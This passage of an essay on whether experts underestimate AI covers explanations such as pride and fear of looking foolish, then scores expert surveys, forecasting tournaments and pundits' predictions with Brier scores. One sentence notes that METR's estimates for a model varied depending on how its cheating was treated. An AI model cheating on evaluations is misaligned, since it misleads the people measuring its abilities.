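Turing suspected that clever people were prone to pride rather than humility when judging whether machines could think. His 1950 paper on the question described a "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be so dreadful that we should hope and believe they cannot. He expected this objection to be strong in intellectual people, because "they value the power of thinking more highly than others" and are more likely to base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not think the objection deserved a refutation and suggested consolation instead.

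Mikhail Belkin, one of four academics who argued in *Nature* that human-level AI has already arrived, gives a recent version. Johnson quotes him as saying that the topic is emotionally charged because it "challenges human exceptionalism". Copernicus removed humans from the centre of the universe and Darwin denied them a privileged place in nature, and Belkin thinks we must now accept that there are more kinds of mind than we had imagined. Hofstadter also attributes the AI effect to pride, saying that people want to keep humanity special.

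The comparison with Copernicus and Darwin is a warning to people who find the idea of machine intelligence insulting, but it is not evidence that machines are intelligent, because plenty of unflattering theories have been false.

Pride is also a poor explanation of which experts doubt that machines can be intelligent. Belkin and his co-authors are professors, and Hassabis and Karpathy have spent their lives doing intellectual work, yet none of them doubts it. Developers can also be proud of the machines they build. People who owe their success to abstract reasoning might exaggerate what a machine could achieve by reasoning alone, just as they overrate their own reasoning. Pride might therefore lead one expert to dismiss AI and another to expect far too much of it, so it explains very little unless we can say which experts will react in which way.

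### Fear of looking foolish

Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, put more emphasis on what other people will think. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors in the room ignored it. Each student could see that something might be wrong, but nobody wanted to be the only person to panic.

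Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm mainly signals that it is socially acceptable to leave the building. He expected no such signal for AGI, because every piece of evidence would be open to dispute until the end. Researchers who were privately worried would wait for others to speak first and take each other's silence as a sign that there was nothing to worry about.

Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident machines would not do within two years. They had been confident that AGI was decades away, but they hesitated over this question and answered it much more tentatively. He took this as a sign that their confidence was not based on a detailed understanding of what AI could soon do. A less damning explanation is that it is harder to forecast exactly where a technology will be in two years than to judge that a distant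 goal is still distant.

In *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book from the same year, Yudkowsky attacked what he called "modest epistemology", the policy of giving up your own conclusion whenever most experts or other sensible people disagree. Deferring to experts is usually wise, particularly outside your own subject, but it works badly if the experts are deferring too. If ten researchers study a question and 90 others adopt the majority view among those ten, 100 researchers may appear to agree although only ten have looked at the evidence.

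The fear of looking foolish can also discourage scepticism. Someone at a company where everyone expects AGI within three years might feel foolish for saying it will take 30. The fear keeps people close to what their colleagues seem to think, so its effect depends on where they work.

### Misjudging colleagues' opinions

Experts can also be wrong about what their colleagues think. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people from AI research, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. They asked how likely it was that "digital minds", computer systems capable of subjective experience, would exist by 2040. They also asked participants to guess the median answer in their own group of experts.

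| Group | Participants | Average guess | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |

The AI experts' guess was 18 percentage points too low, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The seven forecasters overestimated their colleagues' confidence by about a factor of two.

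Caviola and Saad mention social or professional pressure as one possible explanation. If AI experts avoid saying publicly that digital minds may arrive soon, their colleagues will think the opinion is rarer than it is. Participants may instead have believed that they had special knowledge or that other people were generally too conservative. They may also have failed to allow for who takes part in such surveys. The researchers acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds plausible or important.

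If the pressure is real, it could reinforce itself. Suppose experts privately think the chance is 50%, believe their colleagues would say 32%, and compromise by saying 41% in public. Anyone who hears that figure will underestimate what these experts think, and may lower their own public estimate too.

This is only indirect evidence about machine intelligence, because the survey defines a digital mind as a conscious system, not an intelligent one. Someone could believe that a machine will soon do all of mathematics without being conscious. Most participants did not expect digital minds to arrive before AGI, so they treated the two as separate. The survey also did not measure participants' modesty. The AI experts' own figures were higher than those they expected from their colleagues, which fits professional caution better than a habit of underrating machines even in private.

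### How to test the modesty hypothesis

None of the evidence so far tests the modesty hypothesis directly. Kruger and Dunning did not ask about machines, Caplan's interviewers rated other people, and Caviola and Saad asked about consciousness. A direct test would have to measure modesty and judgements of machines in the same people. Researchers could recruit several hundred mathematicians and programmers, some of whom work on AI, and proceed as follows:

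1. Give everyone two reasoning tests and ask them to estimate their rank on each. Use the first test to divide people by ability and the second to measure how much they underrate themselves, so that luck on a single test does not look like modesty.
2. Ask how important intelligence is to success in general and to their own self-respect.
3. Show them solutions to problems and ask how much intelligence each solution required. Tell half the participants that a person wrote a given solution and the other half that a machine did.
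4. Ask them to predict how well a particular new model will do on a set of tasks that nobody has yet given it, and pay them for accuracy.
5. Have a random half make their predictions anonymously, and tell the other half that their colleagues will see the predictions with their names.

Once the model has done the tasks, the researchers can calculate how far each person underestimated it. If modesty is the cause, people who underrate themselves should also underrate the model, even when they are anonymous and paid to be accurate. If pride is the cause, the people whose self-respect depends most on their intelligence should underestimate the model most, and they should judge solutions most harshly when those are labelled as a machine's. If professional caution is the cause, people should make lower predictions if their colleagues will see those predictions.

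The researchers would also need to record how much each person had used the best available models. Someone who has tried only a free chatbot may underestimate a new model out of ignorance, and without that record the researchers could easily mistake the ignorance for humility.

### Incentives to overclaim, and why motives do not settle arguments

Strong incentives to exaggerate would also work against any humility norm. AI companies need investors, customers and staff, and academics benefit when their results sound important. Bowman thinks hype is probably worst in company publicity and the press, but he finds it in research too. His clearest example is a 2018 paper's claim that machine translation had reached human parity, which later researchers judged severely overstated. We therefore cannot correct for humility by raising every expert's estimate, because some experts have a financial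 interest in exaggerating.

Sceptics have incentives too. LeCun's company is building an alternative to language models, and critics known for doubting AI may find it embarrassing to change their minds. Almost anyone in the debate could accuse an opponent of having a motive, and many would be right.

The writer C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for the mistake of explaining why someone holds a false belief before showing that it is false. His fictional Ezekiel Bulver discovers the method as a child, when he hears his parents argue. His father says that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man," though the claim is true whatever his father's motive for making it.

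The same applies to LeCun's argument that small errors in a language model's answer must add up to failure. We can check its assumptions without knowing anything about his character or his investors.

Motives matter more when people ask us to trust their judgement. They can affect which results researchers publish, so a collection of accurate papers can be misleading overall. They also matter when an expert's reasons are partly a feeling, as Karpathy's were when he said that AGI was ten years away. Nobody can check a feeling step by step, so we have to ask how reliable the person is. We can learn a little about that from an expert's modesty, pride or pay, but much more from how their earlier forecasts turned out.

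## How accurate have expert surveys and forecasting tournaments been?

Since 2016, researchers have repeatedly asked AI experts and practised forecasters for predictions with dates and probabilities, and many of the dates have passed. Most of these predictions concern particular tests or tasks a few years ahead. Nobody can yet score the experts' typical dates for AGI, which are more than a decade away.

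### How the Brier score works

People often score yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, which the forecasting site Metaculus defines as the mean squared error:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose some experts give a 21.4% chance to an event that then happens. Their score is (0.214 − 1)², or about 0.62. If the event had not happened, they would have scored 0.214², or about 0.05. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 either way.

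The squaring gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.21. She can expect 0.30 if she says 100% instead, and 0.25 if she says 50%.

A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. Someone who knows little about 20 far-fetched events can give each a 5% chance and score 0.0025 if none happens. So a score is informative only when compared with the score of another person, or of a simple rule, on the same questions.

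### The 2016 survey and its 32 milestones

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes the first of these surveys, which Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran with three other researchers. The 352 respondents had all published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Among other things, the survey covered 32 fairly narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a school essay. For each, respondents estimated how many years it would be before AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do it. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it within a year, whether or not it chose to.

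Patrick Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the results after six and a half years. He judged that AI had publicly reached 10 of the 32 milestones, and estimated that the experts had expected about nine. He first gave their median forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, then raised it to 0.21 after changing his mind about two milestones.

For comparison, Levermore calculated that the experts would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner. He concluded that they had done fairly well.

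The experts were right about the overall pace, but their score is weaker evidence that they knew which tasks would be achieved first. They expected nine of the 32 tasks to be achieved, and ten were. Someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave each a 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored about 0.22, almost the same as the experts. This comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, because Levermore often rounded their probabilities down instead of estimating the values in between. He also had to judge whether a system had met each task's description, and thought the true number of successes could be anywhere from seven to 15.

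Scott Alexander graded the same milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, and reached a similar conclusion using a different method. If a forecaster's 50% dates are sound, events should come before them about as often as after. By his count, six milestones came earlier than the experts' median date and six came later or were overdue. Only one fell outside their 90% range. The experts had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

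However, the early and late milestones were of different kinds. The blog Planned Obsolescence points out that AI had progressed faster than expected in language and programming and slower in games and robotics. The experts' two biases happened to cancel out, so the survey as a whole looked unbiased, but anyone who used it to predict when machines would write and program well would have picked too late a date.

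### The same questions in 2022

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents. This time the experts did much worse. Alexander counted nine milestones that came before the experts' median dates and none that came after. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early.

The table compares the median dates from both surveys for some of the milestones. The last column follows Alexander's grading in 2023.

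| Milestone | 2016 experts | 2022 experts | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
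| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

The experts surveyed in 2022 predicted that AI would take years to reach some milestones it had already reached. The poker program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals, including a World Series champion, in 2019, but the experts didn't expect a machine that good until 2027. Some may have assumed that nobody would ask about a task machines could already do, and so thought the question described a harder one.

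That excuse does not apply to the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. Alexander also found that the order in which they expected AI to manage the tasks correlated only weakly with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2.

His explanation is that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded right instead of really forecasting: a few years for an easy task, five to ten for a moderately hard one and about 50 for a very hard one. If everyone did this, the median date would have moved six years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. It moved three years later, halfway between that and no change. On this account the 2016 experts were partly lucky, because "five to ten years" happened to be right for language tasks in 2016 but was badly wrong in 2022.

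Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, respondents moved the date for the mathematics milestone 29 years earlier. If mathematicians confirm the strongest results announced in the autumn of 2026, the 2022 date was still about a decade too late, and the 2016 date about 40 years too late. By contrast, the first forecast for laundry was too early, since household robots still struggle with such work five years after the date the experts gave.

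### Steinhardt's contests on MATH and MMLU

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores AI systems would get on two benchmarks a year later. The first, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The second, MATH, has problems from competitions for strong high-school students, and computer science undergraduates who tried it scored between 40% and 90%.

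| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | 13% | 50% |

The superforecasters expected models to gain six points on MATH, but the models gained 43. The forecasters had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely, so both their central guess and their stated uncertainty were too low.

Like the superforecasters, specialists had expected slow progress on MATH. The paper that introduced the benchmark reported that scores were rising very slowly as models grew, and predicted that large gains would need better algorithms. Steinhardt's forecast was even lower than the superforecasters', although he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues.

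He did much better the next year. In mid-2022 he published a range of forecasts for July 2023, and the actual MATH score fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU score fell at his 66th percentile, so both were close to the middle of his range. Two questions are too few to show that he had learned to forecast, but they do show that a large surprise isn't always followed by another.

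### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest direct contest between specialists and superforecasters ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered up to 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

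AI surprised both groups. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results that were later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* It also gives the Brier score each forecast would earn if scored as a single yes-or-no question. QuALITY is a test of reading long passages.

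| Result | Experts | Brier score | Superforecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 0.58 | 9.7% | 0.82 |

The experts did better on all four, but a 50% forecast, which scores 0.25, would have done better still. The questions on MATH and MMLU are the most troubling because superforecasters had badly underestimated progress on both benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest, and his results were available during the new tournament.

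Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. This may be partly because the specialists overestimated progress in other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The experts had expected 60 times as much, and the superforecasters 32 times. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The tournament therefore gives no general reason to trust either specialists or generalists more.

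Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the average participant did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the existing trend. This is partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On the Olympiad question, however, assuming no change would have failed completely.

The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, a large improvement. It may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it was no more accurate than extending the trend.

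Some of the tournament's other forecasts may turn out to be worse. In 2023, the blog Planned Obsolescence reported that both groups expected the most expensive AI training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. The blog itself predicted that a run would probably cost over $1 billion by 2025. A commenter on the post who had checked the tournament's records said that the experts began with much higher figures and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters. If so, those discussions may have made the experts less accurate on this question.

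### The Metaculus tournament

Forecasters have also underestimated benchmark scores when they had a financial reason to be careful. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money and 111 questions covering periods from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers.

An analysis for Open Philanthropy tested whether the forecasts tended to be too high or too low. Each forecast was a spread of probabilities over possible values. Over all 69 questions, the true values landed in the lower and upper parts of those spreads equally often, as expected if forecasters have no bias.

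As with the 2016 milestones, however, this balance came from opposite errors cancelling out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that difference.

The analysis gives reasons to doubt one reading of the results, that AI kept beating expectations on tests while its influence outside them lagged. Some of the computing questions were about the world's top 500 supercomputers, which people mostly use for scientific simulation rather than AI. The number of papers published in six months may depend on conference deadlines. And most of the questions closed before ChatGPT appeared or very soon afterwards, too early to reflect much of its economic effect.

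The forecasts were also not very accurate. Metaculus used a logarithmic score for these questions. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole permitted range gets zero. The tournament average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site, and about 30% of the forecasts scored worse than an even spread. The tournament's questions may have been harder than most.

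An analysis of a sample of Metaculus's AI questions gave its users a Brier score of 0.237 on those with yes-or-no answers, barely better than always saying 50%. Metaculus responded by reviewing a larger set of 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. It found that its forecasts robustly outperformed simple baselines but were less accurate on AI than on other subjects.

### The survey on 2025

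The forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, collected them from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The respondents were mostly young enthusiasts, unlike the academics who answered Grace's surveys. Most of those who had worked on or studied AI had done so for five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

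Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results at the end of the year. The starting scores are the ones AI Digest first gave the respondents.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
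| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because some respondents answered after OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24%. As AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains, that score was already above the median that earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025, so they were off by a whole year. The later respondents raised the overall median to 40%.

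The 20-point miss on Cybench was also partly due to a starting score that was ten points too low. AI Digest did not know that a US government institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. Even if every respondent had added ten points to their forecast, the median would still have been ten points too low. Some respondents also expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that wins hacking competitions might attract unwelcome attention.

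The respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark may have been at fault. OpenAI's audit later found faulty tests that might have made it hard for a model to score much above 84%, however good it was at programming, unless it had memorised the official fixes.

On questions that weren't about benchmarks, some forecasts were too low and others too high. The median respondent expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The starting figure was again out of date. Even with a correct one, many forecasts would have been too low, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold during the year and many respondents had assumed that it would double or triple. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

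Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting by themselves and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch counted all three as having happened, so the average Brier score was about 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. With only three questions, that score depends almost entirely on the 30% forecast. It also depends on Epoch's judgement, because OpenAI changed its rating system during the year and AI Digest had earlier expected to leave the weapons question unscored.

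Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted test scores about as accurately as those who expected them sooner. Someone can predict next year's scores correctly and still be wrong about what they imply, so accurate score predictions are weak evidence of whose AGI date is better.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

One-off surveys can't show whether the same people's forecasts improve. Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks a standing group of AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and superforecasters for new predictions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half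 of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

It is too early to judge the panel's accuracy, but early signs point to the familiar error of underestimating progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was doing so substantially.

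A forecast about mathematics may be a more striking example. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a $1 million prize. If the proof that Alpoge announced in November 2026 is correct, the event happened 14 years before the deadline. The forecast would still get a respectable Brier score of 0.16, because the score doesn't depend on how early an event happens.

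LEAP has also shown how easily readers can misunderstand a forecast. To avoid arguing later over whether progress had been "rapid", the organisers asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say so in 2030. They first reported the average answer, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics objected, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now carries the corrected wording. The two statements can differ greatly. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would still be 23%, but every expert would be certain that most of the panel would not choose it.

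The panel's forecasts of AGI have a similar form. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' figures therefore imply a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), although people often quote that year as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The definition was demanding, since a system had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

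In the same round, the panel forecast how METR's time horizons would grow. METR's measurements may not be good enough to score these forecasts, which should otherwise provide a quick test of the experts. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, varied so much depending on how it treated cheating that two experts with very different forecasts could both claim to have been right about that model.

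### Dates for AGI and the wording of the question

For AGI itself, we can so far check only whether experts' dates have been stable. Respondents to Grace's surveys forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents had to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. In a separate question, respondents forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance.

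| Survey | Responses | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026. Researchers answered the survey in December 2024, so the 2042 forecast was already 21 months old when it was published. It predates the models that now write most of the code at AI companies and all of the mathematical results of 2026.

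Between 2016 and 2024, the time experts expected to wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. That drop is larger than the eight years that passed, so the experts were not simply predicting that AI is always the same number of years away. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 the organisers also widened the survey from two conferences to six publication venues, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), so some of the change could reflect who answered.

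Repeated revisions in the same direction are a mild sign that experts are slow to take evidence into account. If they had already used all of it, nobody could have predicted the direction of their next revision. The forecast date for machines doing every task moved earlier three times in a row, which fits the view that experts react too slowly to progress. This is weak evidence, because three such moves would happen one time in eight by chance, and the forecast date for every occupation moved 26 years later in 2022 before it began to move earlier.

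The gap between the two columns is a more serious problem. Jobs are made of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. In the 2024 survey it was 56 years later, so the two answers cannot both be good forecasts.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines. That would explain a long gap, but Grace asked only when such machines "could be built". If professional analysts assumed the question included adoption, busy respondents may have done the same.

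Alexander suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. The question about all occupations followed several questions about particular jobs, which may have made it harder to imagine a machine doing every one of them. "Every task" is more abstract, so difficult examples come to mind less easily.

Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. The organisers asked half the respondents for the year by which the chance of an event would reach a certain level, and the other half for the chance by a certain year. In 2016 the first group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task within 40 years, while the second group gave 30%. Respondents also gave AI an even chance of writing a top-40 song within ten years, but the median was 27.5% when the organisers asked directly for the chance within ten years. Levermore looked at ten of the narrow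 tasks and found this difference in five, no difference in three and the opposite difference in two. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such choices can move the forecast date for AGI by 10 to 15 years.

A single median year hides most of this. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the questions about tasks and occupations and reporting a range. The experts' pooled answers then give a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range represents their answers more fairly than the single year 2042.

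The respondents also don't represent everyone who works on AI. According to Portfolio, about 10% of the 19,874 people invited to the 2024 survey replied. The organisers think it underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at the conferences where the organisers find people to invite. Those researchers see the newest models first and often expect faster progress. Including more of them would probably have made the median forecast earlier, though not necessarily more accurate.

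### Why several misses can be one mistake

Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores in most of these exercises, often by a lot. But counting each miss separately overstates the evidence, because language models improved at mathematics, reading and general knowledge at the same time and for much the same reasons. Someone who underestimated this overall improvement would have made forecasts that were too low for MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad.

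How badly forecasters did in the 2022 tournament depends partly on whether its four AI results were independent. If they were, the experts' probabilities imply a chance of only about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000, which would leave both groups with little credibility. If all four depended on a single cause, the chance of all of them happening could have been as high as that of the least likely one, about 1 in 12 for the experts and 1 in 43 for the superforecasters. Both groups would still have done badly, but they may have made one large mistake rather than four.

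The later successes have the same weakness. Epoch notes that scores on the five benchmarks for 2025 tend to rise together, so a respondent who judged the general pace correctly would have come close on several. The survey also covered only one year, and the same respondents could have done much worse if progress that year had been slower or faster.

Forecasts of real-world outcomes have erred less consistently in one direction. Participants in the Metaculus tournament expected too much computing power and too many papers. Respondents to the survey about 2025 expected too little revenue and too much public concern. A company's revenue depends on how good its models are, but also on prices, contracts and how many customers have heard of them. So we can't correct an expert's forecast about jobs or economic growth by adding the amount by which experts underestimated scores on the MATH benchmark.

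Correcting AGI dates in this way would be even riskier. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to check how reliable its methods are. In the 2022 tournament, the best attempt so far to link short-range forecasting skill to long-range judgement, people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no relation to their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

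The tournament's next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about advanced AI for decades, will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he hasn't, both groups will score below 0.01, so their scores will barely differ. If he has, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83.

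## How have the predictions of well-known sceptics and enthusiasts turned out?

Well-known sceptics and enthusiasts choose and word their own questions and often judge their own answers, so their records are much harder to compare than those of forecasters who all answer the same questions in a survey or tournament.

Ray Kurzweil's admirers say that 86% of his predictions came true. The software engineer Dan Luu went through the same predictions and found that only 7% had. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu argues that people still cite the higher figure because hardly anyone checks the details. Luu's figure is itself one person's judgement, but the gap of 79 percentage points shows how much a forecaster's record can depend on who scores it.

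Vaguely worded predictions give the person scoring them more freedom. Gary Marcus wrote that his seven main predictions for 2024 were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for OpenAI's o3. One of the seven was that companies would release seven to ten models as good as GPT-4. By another count, they released more than 20. A generous scorer would credit Marcus with foreseeing a crowded market, while a strict one would mark him wrong because even his upper figure was less than half that count.

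How well each side appears to have done also depends on which predictions are counted. Jessica Taylor, who collects and scores AI forecasts every year, found in *2025 in AI predictions* that most of those due in 2025 had overestimated AI. She warns that people who expect striking progress are more likely to make striking short-term predictions. Collecting only the boldest claims of sceptics could make sceptics look just as bad.

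### How nine safe predictions hide one miss

Suppose Ruth makes ten predictions for the coming year. She is 95% sure of each of the first nine, which include predictions that chatbots will still make mistakes and that copyright lawsuits will continue. The tenth is that a machine will prove an important open conjecture, and she gives it a 10% chance. Tom agrees with her about the first nine but gives the proof a 70% chance. The nine safe predictions come true, and a machine proves the conjecture.

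| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions right | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Brier score on each safe prediction | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Brier score on the conjecture | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Average Brier score | 0.083 | 0.011 |

Ruth can truthfully claim 90% accuracy, and her average is far better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. If she had added 90 more safe predictions, she would have been right 99% of the time and her average would have matched Tom's, but she would still have been badly wrong about the only question on which they disagreed. Enthusiasts can raise their accuracy in the same way by predicting that test scores will rise and that companies will build larger data centres.

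### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, whose list of forecasting mistakes was discussed earlier, has kept one of the most careful personal records. On 1 January 2018 he made dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to mark them every January until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) explains his three labels: "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, and "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. He never changes the original wording and marks each prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

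Brooks's most clearly successful forecasts are about self-driving cars. He keeps a list of 20 forecasts that industry executives made around 2017. Eighteen have come due, and he counts none as fulfilled. He predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, Google's taxi company, served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong.

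Predictions labelled "no earlier than" are easier to get right, however, because they can fail only if the event comes early. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027. The share was below 8.5% in 2025, though some people had thought his prediction far too pessimistic. It counts as correct, although Brooks admits he was much too optimistic. His predictions with both an earliest and a latest date are riskier and more informative.

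Brooks's most awkward case is his prediction that no driverless taxi would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked in a major American city before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He had added a category called "hemming and hawing" for such cases, and he did not mark himself wrong, because people at a remote centre help the cars when they get stuck.

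Brooks has good evidence that human help matters. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent requests for people to confirm what to do at many of the junctions, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked the streets. Brooks also complains that the cars choose where to pick him up and often stop short of his house.

But he has not applied the same standard throughout. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in the summer of 2026, he agreed to count services with remote helpers towards the 50 cities, on the grounds that the world had changed since he made the prediction. If he also counted them in San Francisco, where most passengers would say they had taken a driverless taxi, his 2032 prediction would probably be wrong.

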